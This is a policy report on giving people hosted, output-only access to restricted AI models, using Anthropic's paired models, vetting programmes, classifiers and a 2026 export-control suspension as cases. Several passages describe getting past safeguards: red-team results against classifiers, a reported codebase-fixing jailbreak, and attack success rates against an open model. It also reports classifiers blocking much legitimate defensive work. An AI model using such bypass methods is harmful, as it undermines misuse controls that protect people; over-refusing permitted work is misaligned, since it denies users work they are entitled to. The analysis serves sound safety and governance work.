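# Output-only access to restricted AI models: sharing benefits, limiting misuse and protecting users

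## How people can use a restricted model without holding it

Output-only access lets people use an AI model without giving them the model itself. The model stays on machines that its developer controls or rents. Users send requests and receive only what the model produces.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model without asking permission. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers and businesses benefit considerably from such releases. However, people with bad intentions can remove the safeguards, and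 the developer can never recall the weights.

A developer can keep a model's weights and still let customers use the model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends requests to the model through the API and receives its answers. People can also type requests into a chat window. If a developer thinks a model, or a version of it with fewer safeguards, is too dangerous for the general public, the developer may offer it as a restricted model, available only to approved users.

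### The path of one request

Suppose a security engineer at a hospital finds a flaw in its patient records software and asks an AI model whether an intruder could exploit it. This is a dual-use request, since an attacker might ask the same thing in the same words. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published documentation on most of what would happen next. It sells one version of its strongest model to the public as Claude Fable, and a less restricted version to vetted customers as Claude Mythos.

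The hospital has to apply for access before the engineer can use the model. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number and describes its security work, while a person applying alone shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. There are several levels of access, and higher levels require more proof. If the application succeeds, Anthropic issues a grant to the hospital, and an administrator there attaches it to a workspace, a separate compartment of the hospital's account. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, the grant covers only the API traffic from that workspace. When the engineer's request arrives, the provider can identify which organisation and workspace sent it and look up what that workspace may do. This check doesn't show what the engineer means to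 do with the answer.

The provider then screens the prompt with classifiers. Anthropic's launch announcement of June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes these as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. A classifier needs the text of a prompt to sort it, so the provider's software processes everything the engineer wrote, including any confidential code pasted in. No employee has to read it. The engineer does not see the classifier or exactly which prompts it would block.

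The model then runs on Anthropic's machines or those of a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. Current models produce long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the engineer doesn't receive that either, so output-only access covers only part of what the model produces. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, users of those two models receive a summary of the reasoning or an empty field, never the raw text.

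Output can be screened while the model is writing it. Older systems used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer alone as it streamed out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) proposes replacing the prompt classifier with an "exchange classifier", which keeps evaluating the answer in light of the question. This might help in a case like the hospital's, because the same ten lines of code can be a harmless reply to one question and a working attack in reply to another. The paper also reports that human testers sent the older design about 695,000 queries and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. That is a low rate, roughly one for every 53,000 attempts, but a patient attacker needs only one vulnerability. During the test, the classifiers were set to refuse about 0.1% of a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations.

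If no classifier flags anything, the engineer receives the answer. If one does, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says the engineer's software receives a message marked as a refusal, usually with a broad category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a sentence of explanation. The refusal can come before the model has produced any text or partway through an answer, in which case Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. Often another Claude model answers instead, and the response names the model that wrote it.

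One refusal category covers requests that could help someone develop a competing AI model, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. The safeguards that keep attack code from criminals therefore also protect Anthropic's business. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger this refusal.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a default of 30 days for keeping prompts and outputs from Fable and Mythos, with exemptions for some organisations. If the hospital reaches Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the record stays on that company's servers. Automated systems check these records later because some misuse only shows across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one blocked prompt in the hope that one gets through. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. After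 an automated flag, a small group of approved reviewers can read them, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Eligible organisations can add audit logs that let them see this access, while others have to rely on Anthropic's account.

### Structured access, 2022

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, set out the theory behind this arrangement before it had most of these parts, and named it "structured access". AI researchers were debating "publication norms", meaning which code, models and findings a laboratory should publish and which it should hold back. In his chapter *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that this treated a model purely as information. A model is a file that people can copy, but it is also a tool, and a developer can let people use it in some ways and not others, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms of a building.

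He gave structured access two aims. The first is to keep people from using the system harmfully, whether or not they intend harm. The controls can be in the software or in the procedures around it. For example, a developer that doesn't want its language model making medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who want diagnoses. The second aim is to stop users from getting around these controls by modifying the model or building their own copy. The controls would do little otherwise, since anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove safeguards they don't want.

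Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Approved users reached it through a web page or an API. OpenAI sorted proposed uses into those it considered generally safe (pulling keywords out of a passage), those it forbade (spam) and those it judged case by case (writing social media posts). It could monitor how people used the model and cut off anyone who broke the rules. Shevlane acknowledged that OpenAI had commercial motives as well as a fear of mass-produced disinformation. Some of the detail is now dated. OpenAI then wanted to stop outside developers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, but such chatbots have since become the most familiar form of the technology.

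Shevlane argued against publishing a model with only the dangerous parts held back, because practical know-how has no "sweet spot" at which a user knows enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive replies. Users could do nothing with it until they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Published information also spreads beyond its first recipients. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a shorter piece by Shevlane, connected this to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects are clear, it is too late to reverse them. A developer that hosts its own model can still narrow what the model does or switch it off.

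A developer can also keep the weights and publish only a few chosen results. In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave biologists its AlphaFold system's predictions for proteins associated with COVID-19, but did not build an interface for them to use. Shevlane grouped this with cloud access because the model never left DeepMind's hardware. For this report, it matters more that DeepMind chose the questions, whereas users with output-only access ask their own. This makes output-only access far more useful to them, but it also creates nearly all of the monitoring problem, because users disclose what they are working on through their queries, which readers of published protein structures don't have to do.

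Some services fall in between. Anthropic lets approved security firms run Claude for a customer if the customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output, and receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes an access decision as a choice about which groups get what style of access to which aspects of a model. Output-only access allows the style the paper calls sampling and withholds others, such as inspecting or modifying the model. The paper also warns that users may be able to extract information about one part of a model through their access to another. Somebody who collects enough outputs can train a new model on them, a practice known as distillation. Keeping the weights in-house stops people from copying the file but gives weaker protection against this kind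 of imitation. Shevlane had suggested query quotas as a defence, and Anthropic now runs classifiers to detect distillation.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic's paired models are a current example. In April 2026 the company released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, and said it hoped to open models of that strength to everyone once it had adequate safeguards. On 9 June it launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for the restricted group. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly this happened, since Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months earlier. The model had not become any weaker in that time, but Anthropic had built screens that it trusted.

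The current versions, both numbered 5.2, date from 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are "the same underlying model". They cost the same to use but have different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers flag a cybersecurity request, an older and less capable model, Opus 4.8, usually answers it. Flagged biology requests go to another, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* adds that this switch is automatic in most of the company's own applications, but API customers have to set it up.

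How much the safeguards matter depends heavily on who is using the model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Most people would never notice that difference. On offensive hacking, by contrast, Anthropic reported at the June launch that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on its tests. It also reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But that average covers all users, and the hospital's engineer may run into the classifiers every working day.

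A restricted model can be little more than a set of permissions attached to a model that everyone else is using too. The June developer guide described Mythos as simply the model with its safeguards off. By October, Anthropic was adjusting the safeguards to each approved customer's level of access, and it warned that some permitted work might still be blocked. It had also planned to give biologists Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones.

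Events since the June launch also support the claim that hosted access is reversible. Anthropic suspended access to both models and later restored it. Mythos 5 returned to a set of US organisations only after the US government, which had placed it under export controls, approved. No developer or government could have suspended access to a model with open weights. The suspension also showed customers that they can lose access to a hosted model while their work depends on it.

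### What "verified" can mean, and who has a stake

People who discuss sharing a model's outputs often promise that somebody will verify them first, but "verified output" has no settled meaning and can refer to three different things. A screened output is one that a person or classifier has checked for harmful content before release. A checkable output is one whose correctness the recipient can test without trusting the model, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check line by line. An attributed output comes with evidence of which model and settings produced it. A simple example is the line in a Claude response that names the answering model, which is backed only by Anthropic's word.

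An output can easily have one of these properties without the others. For example, a program can pass every screen for harmful content and still be wrong, and a proof can be correct even if nobody knows which model wrote it.

Output-only access involves three competing interests. People outside the developer's circle want the benefits to spread widely, and they have reason to be uneasy when one company decides who gets what. Shevlane conceded that structured access gives the developer that power in practice, and he looked to governments or independent bodies to set the terms. The second interest is limiting misuse, which favours strict vetting, broad classifiers and long records. The third is protecting users from harm caused by monitoring. In 2022 Shevlane left for later work the question of how a provider can respect users' privacy while monitoring them for safety. This question matters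 to the hospital's engineer, who had to describe an unrepaired security flaw in the hospital's systems to get help. By default, a copy of that description will stay on someone else's server for the next 30 days.

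## Does sharing outputs share the benefits?

The case for output-only access rests on four claims:

1. Most of a model's benefit reaches people through its outputs.
2. A provider can withhold harmful outputs without losing most of the useful ones.
3. Open-weight models lag far enough behind for the restriction to matter.
4. Whoever controls access will allot it fairly and keep it available.

Together, the four claims describe a bargain in which people outside the developer's circle give up possession of the model and in return get almost everything useful it can do, along with a somewhat safer world. The bargain holds only if all four claims are true. A company with excellent filters could still break it by suddenly cutting off half its users.

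### What people get when they get outputs

OpenAI's 2018 charter names "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle, but a company or government could distribute several different things. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes between sharing resources, access and profits. Sharing resources means giving countries the computing power, data, trained staff and information about training methods they need to develop and run AI themselves. Sharing access means letting more people use finished systems through apps, APIs or open-weight models. Sharing profits means transferring money, for example through a global fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends.

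Whether a country would prefer money, resources or access depends on what it wants. Money is the most flexible for the recipient, though companies may resist giving it. Resources suit a government that wants its own AI industry and some influence over how the technology develops, but sharing them also spreads the capacity to build dangerous systems. Access is probably the easiest to arrange, since a company can charge less in poorer countries. It can raise productivity and improve public services, but it leaves the recipient reliant on systems that others control.

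Output-only access is a narrow form of sharing access. The claim that most of the benefit comes through outputs is plausible if "benefit" means faster growth or better medicine, but much weaker if it includes a country's ability to make and shape its own technology, which the GovAI report treats as a separate reason for sharing AI.

OpenAI has a counterpart to Anthropic's arrangement in which approved security firms run Claude for their customers. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the August 2026 expansion of Daybreak Cyber Partners, which gives approved firms access to OpenAI's security models. The firms include consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. One level of access, Daybreak Blue, supports general defensive work. Another, Daybreak Red, is for more closely supervised jobs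 such as penetration testing, in which a hired team tries to break into a client's systems. The partner and the client agree on what the partner may test, and the partner's staff review the findings with the client before anyone acts on them. The client receives the findings and help with repairs, but not access to the model.

Hiring a consultancy that has access to the model might be better than direct access for the hospital whose engineer found a flaw in its patient records software. The engineer would not have to pass vetting or learn to use the model well, and someone who does this work every week would judge which flaws matter. But the hospital would have to afford the consultancy, and it would be disclosing its weak points to the consultancy and probably to OpenAI.

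Schemes like this depend on the flaws they find being fixed. There is now some evidence on how often that happens, most of it from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the first group of about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain, and keeps a public ledger of what it finds there.

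Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reviewed that ledger in November and was not impressed. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Poireault (2026) covered the review for Infosecurity Magazine in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic had reported 4,866 flaws to maintainers besides the 217, so on these figures maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they had heard about. The pace was also getting worse, as the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September.

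Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, an article on the German site KIberblick, accepts part of the criticism but points out that the ledger covers only open-source software. When Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and patches it privately, no entry appears. The true number of repairs under Glasswing must therefore be higher than these numbers show, perhaps much higher, but outsiders cannot count them. If so, the benefit has gone disproportionately to companies with engineers to spare, while volunteers have received a long list of flaws to fix.

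Human review has been the bottleneck at Anthropic too. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had over 29,000 candidate flaws by October and had reviewed about 6,000 of them by hand. Anthropic now offers free scans to open-source projects that sign up. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the checking to the maintainers. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Maintainers have to read a mistaken report before they can reject it, so many unchecked outputs can leave recipients worse off.

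OpenAI concedes in its Daybreak announcement that "a vulnerability report does not protect an organization." Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that security experts said much the same in October, when Anthropic reorganised its access into three tiers.

This is not a reason to release the weights, because giving every maintainer a private copy of Mythos would produce even more findings for the same few people to deal with. A model can also help write repairs, but it can do that from Anthropic's servers. Judging by the ledger, the number of outputs is a poor measure of benefits. Recipients like these probably need money or staff along with access, which in GovAI's terms means sharing resources too.

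### Holding back the harmful part

A provider that hosts a model can release some outputs and withhold others. How much benefit is lost depends on how much the harmful outputs overlap with the useful ones. For most people, they hardly overlap. Translating a contract or planning a lesson doesn't require information that would help someone build a weapon, and Anthropic's scores for Fable and Mythos on scientific tasks differ by less than a point. Classifiers make mistakes, at rates discussed in "What makes an output verified", but even a fairly crude filter would allow this sort of work.

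The claim is weaker in security, where a single output can be both useful and harmful. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model studied security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but had not yet shipped to users. It identified the flaws from the fixes and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. If a victim loaded a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer.

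A published security patch shows attackers where the flaw is, which puts users at risk until they install it. An accurate description of a flaw creates the same risk, and Glasswing and Daybreak exist to produce such descriptions. No sensible screen for harmful content would block a patch, because it is about the most benign code anyone could ask a model to write.

A provider can respond by controlling who receives an output and when, as well as checking what it contains. For example, it can send a finding privately to the maintainer and publish nothing until the fix has reached users. This is reasonable, but it means that in security, a provider can separate useful outputs from harmful ones only if it can tell defenders from attackers. The approach therefore depends heavily on how well the provider vets recipients.

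### How far behind are the open models?

Restricting a model keeps its abilities from attackers only until somebody releases an open-weight model that can do the same things. Researchers usually estimate this delay by taking an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and looking up when a closed model first reached it.

Several groups compared open and closed AI models in 2026. Epoch AI published its estimates in *Open-weight models*. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested one Chinese model in April. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can finish. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the most recent figures for general ability,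 based on a public index of benchmark scores.

| 2026 | Source | What it measured | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| July | AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| September | Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
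| October | Epoch AI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December | Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days |
| December | Raschka | General ability of Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |

The estimates range from about three months to about eight, and some of the spread comes from the method. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December the figure was 93, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. All these estimates also measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes available to customers. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have had models that good for some time before then.

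For hacking, the main reason Anthropic restricted Mythos, the lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months by July 2026. It has roughly held steady since, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI ran both models on new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses for an attacker to find. Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three of them, and neither model completed the hardest. On this evidence, a model with similar hacking ability became available for anyone to download just under five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June.

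It is unclear whether five months is long enough to matter. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had already argued in June that governments could no longer limit these abilities to well-intentioned people. He read a warning from the "Five Eyes" security agencies (those of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that they agreed.

Anthropic has since acknowledged that the head start was temporary. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for the company in September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in saying this. However, CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight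 model for hacking, and AISI had found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

The reply is that even a temporary lead is useful. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. I think this reasoning is sound, but the value of the time depends on how defenders use it, and the Glasswing ledger is discouraging. The 217 fixes took seven months, as long as AISI's highest estimate of the lag in July. Companies patching their own products have surely done better. In open-source software, though, defenders seem to have spent much of the lead finding flaws that were still unrepaired when the open-weight models caught up.

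People also lose less from restriction when the lag is short. If those who can't get Mythos can download a similar model within half a year, the restriction has mostly delayed their benefits. They may also pay less, and so may attackers. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Owning a model and renting one

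Advocates of open weights are usually more concerned about who owns the technology than about months of delay. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, opens its report with the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. His other examples include farmers in East Africa who photograph a diseased cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. Krikorian writes that none of these people asked permission and that "none of them could have rented this".

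He also worries more broadly about power. He says Mozilla exists because one company once tried to own "the front door to the web", and he thinks the same thing is happening again with AI. If the most capable models are available only through two or three companies, those companies decide what everyone else may do with them. Better filters would not resolve this, because he objects to somebody else controlling the filter at all.

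There are also practical arguments for open weights. AISI, which spends much of its time on their dangers, acknowledges that people can run open-weight models privately, without sending data to a provider, and that no provider can later change or withdraw them. With such a model on the hospital's own server, the engineer could describe the unrepaired flaw in full without anyone outside having a record of it. Some safety researchers also need the weights to look inside the model.

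Open weights can help defenders directly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The slow progress through Anthropic's ledger fits Papadatos's view better than Delangue's.

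The advocates' case counts only partly against restricting a few models, because Krikorian's examples are mostly small or specialised systems. A cassava farmer loses nothing when Anthropic keeps Mythos on its own servers. Owning a model is also harder than it sounds. In the developer survey behind Mozilla's report, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Developers most often complained about the cost of computing and infrastructure. A country without data centres therefore gains less from a free download than one might expect.

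The worry about concentrated power is harder to dismiss, because it applies most strongly to the models that companies restrict. The development of open-weight models is also somewhat concentrated. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. These developers could stop releasing new models whenever they like, but they could not switch off the copies that people already have. In June 2026, users of Anthropic's models found out how much this difference can matter.

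### The June 2026 block

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the directive barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

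Anthropic could not immediately sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models kept running. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

The letter gave no specific reasons. Anthropic understood that the government had heard of a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safeguards. As far as Anthropic could tell, the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws, which the company said other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's account, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. But if it is right, the order was prompted by a dual-use request,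 with the same ambiguity as in the Firefox experiment.

Anthropic complied and objected. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also argued that no company could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall it.

Access came back in stages, and on 26 June the government let a small group of US cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AFP report, noted that the block had drawn accusations of government overreach. It also recalled an earlier quarrel in which Anthropic refused to let the government use its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company. These reports don't establish that the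 quarrel influenced the order, but a customer deciding whether to depend on a hosted model might still take it into account.

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks and address them. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. A foreign customer could reasonably wonder what happens when US interests conflict with their own.

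The episode lasted 19 days, and most users could use another model in the meantime, which is the best argument against treating it as proof that hosted access is worthless. Anthropic also had strong commercial reasons to restore access quickly. But the leading American providers are all subject to the same Commerce Department, so signing up with two of them protects a foreign hospital against one company's decisions, though it does little to protect it against the US government's. American firms also regained access to Mythos first, so a foreign organisation in the middle of repairing its systems would have had to wait.

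The next block could be worse for foreign users, even if it is better designed. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI companies and their customers now need to consider internal controls for assessing users' nationality. In June, Americans lost access along with everyone else, which gave both Anthropic and the government a strong reason to settle the matter. If providers can identify foreign users precisely, a future order could leave American customers' access in place, and there would be less domestic pressure to lift it.

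### Access in exchange for commitments

Fair and reliable access would probably need rules that no single company or government could change at will. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, December 2025) treats access and safety as parts of one agreement between countries. It defines benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with help building local skills and institutions, and non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. It also covers what countries in the "Global Majority", roughly Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, would need to have in place to share in the benefits.

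Output-only access fits the non-proliferation pillar well, since it lets a country use a dangerous model without acquiring it. It contributes much less to technology transfer. A government that accepted output-only access as its full share of the benefits would get the part of the framework that best suits the exporting countries.

Dennis and colleagues suggest, however, that countries with leading AI companies could tie access to compliance with safety protocols, which would give other governments a reason to join international agreements. In a shorter summary with the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe making access conditional on "adopting common governance frameworks". For example, a country might promise to guard its data centres against theft and prosecute people who misuse AI, and in return its hospitals and laboratories would get monitored use of the strongest models.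 Hosted access suits such a deal because the supplier can see whether the other side is keeping to the terms of use and can withdraw access if it isn't.

That same power makes the deal risky for the recipient. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to push weaker ones into policies against their interests, and that a frontier state with geopolitical aims might see this as an advantage. The June block also showed that a supplier can cut off access for reasons unrelated to the recipient's behavior. Foreign users had broken no agreement but lost Fable because of a dispute between an American company and its own government.

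A government asked to make lasting security commitments in return for access would therefore want the supplier to make some too, perhaps including a notice period, a short list of permitted grounds for suspension and a way to appeal. It would also want to know what the provider does with the queries, since its ministries would be sending them to a foreign company. Countries could start more modestly by sharing defensive applications, which Clare and colleagues expect to carry fewer risks than most other forms of benefit sharing. Glasswing and Daybreak already do this commercially. Extending them to hospitals and open-source maintainers abroad would not require a treaty, but the repairs would need funding.

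## Who is allowed to ask: identity, credentials and purpose

A provider that offers defensive tools to hospitals and software maintainers has to know who is asking, and the text of a request rarely shows this. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code". A developer might type this before repairing the code, but so might someone who has stolen a copy of it, and the same answer would help both.

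The model can't check whether the word "my" is true. Code carries no proof of ownership, and much of the software worth attacking is open source, so anyone can paste it in. The hospital's engineer doesn't own the patient records software either, but has a good reason to ask about it. Adding context to the prompt doesn't help much. The engineer could describe the hospital and attach a letter from its director, but an attacker could write the same description and forge the letter.

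A provider that looks only at content must therefore apply one rule to everyone who sends the same request. Answering helps some attackers, while refusing turns away defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's public models "block most cyber work". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

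Providers can choose which requests require vetting. In October, Anthropic let anyone use its public models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code, relying on users' word that the code was theirs. It warned that its classifiers might interrupt later steps, such as testing whether an attack on a flaw works, and told professionals whose work was blocked to apply for vetting. This division is sensible because a working attack does damage more directly than a list of flaws. But attackers can start from the list, and defenders often need a working attack to find out which flaws matter.

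### What a provider can check

A provider can try to establish who the user is, what credentials they have, and what the work is for. Evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about the others.

Identity is easier to check than credentials or purpose. A provider that has seen a passport or a company's registration number knows that a real person or firm is behind the account. Checking identity also makes bans harder to evade, because someone who has lost access can't return with just a new email address. But a passport is no evidence that its holder means well or knows anything about security, and a registration number doesn't even identify the person using the account.

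Identity checks also create a privacy risk for users. According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, Anthropic's revised consumer policy allows it to store a scan of the ID, a photo or video, and "facial geometry templates", depending on the method. Some jurisdictions treat those templates as biometric data, and if they leak, users can't change their faces the way they would change a password.

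Standing means a qualification, a record of past work or a position in an institution. Anthropic publishes a detailed list of the evidence it accepts for the middle level of its cyber programme. A company's red team, which attacks its employer's systems to find weaknesses, can offer professional certificates, conference talks or a redacted test report. A testing firm can offer an accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known software flaws. LinkedIn profiles and screenshots usually don't count.

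This sort of evidence establishes competence better than character. The OSCP, one of the certificates on Anthropic's list, goes to people who break into practice machines in an exam, and a skilled criminal could pass it. A CVE credit is somewhat better evidence of character, because it usually means the holder reported a flaw they might have sold, but that person could still sell other flaws.

Providers most want to know an applicant's purpose, but it is also what they are least able to check. Anthropic asks applicants to describe their work. In-house red teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. However, Anthropic receives only this general confirmation, not the individual approvals, and the description of the work has to cover months of future requests.

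A provider could also require proof that a requester controls a live system before its model attacks that system. Companies that issue security certificates for websites often require similar proof by making applicants place a particular file on the site. Anthropic's published requirements include no such check. The check would not prevent misuse involving open-source code, which an attacker can study without controlling any system, and an intruder who already controlled the live system could pass it.

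Users' professional standing does not reliably indicate their purpose, as some cases in biology illustrate. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* covers Anthropic's announcement in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development." The physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily, without legal guardrails. A provider that checked only users' professions would probably have admitted most of them. Anthropic was concerned about how they used the model, which a provider can see only after granting access.

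### Matching the user to the output

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), a paper by Evžen Wybitul, sets out a general design for using such checks. The provider verifies users and records their credentials, for example a post at a virology institute. When a user sends a request, the model drafts an answer, and a classifier checks whether the draft falls into a risk category such as advanced virology. If it does, the system releases the answer only if the user holds the credentials that category requires. Most answers belong to no risk category, so most people would never have to prove their identity or credentials.

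Classifying the output has an advantage over classifying the request alone, because an innocent-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer, and an alarming question can lead to an answer found in textbooks. The design also keeps permissions narrow, so a virologist with access to detailed answers about viruses would get no extra help with breaking into a hospital's network. Approval for Anthropic's cyber programme likewise changes only the cyber safeguards, and the biology safeguards stay on for every user in the programme.

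The classifier is the technically difficult part. A separate, weaker model may fail to interpret some of what the main model writes, and an attacker could exploit that. Wybitul suggests building small expert modules into the main model and training them with gradient routing, which confines what a network learns from certain data to a chosen part of it. The system could then detect that an answer draws on advanced virology by checking whether the virology module was used. The proposal is theoretical and leaves open how to verify users and where to draw the lines between categories.

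The paper's title overstates what the design can do. Matching credentials to categories checks whether a user is qualified, but a credentialed virologist who wanted to hurt people would pass every check. The design is still an improvement because it bases most of the decision on the user rather than the request. A provider can spend an hour looking into an applicant, which it could never do for each prompt.

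*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), by Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposes shaping who gets AI hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do, an approach called "differential access". A developer would promote access to the less risky abilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous by default, while still trying to favour defenders. The design in Wybitul's paper checks people who apply for access. On the differential access view, this is not enough, because the small water utility that most needs help may have nobody with time to apply.

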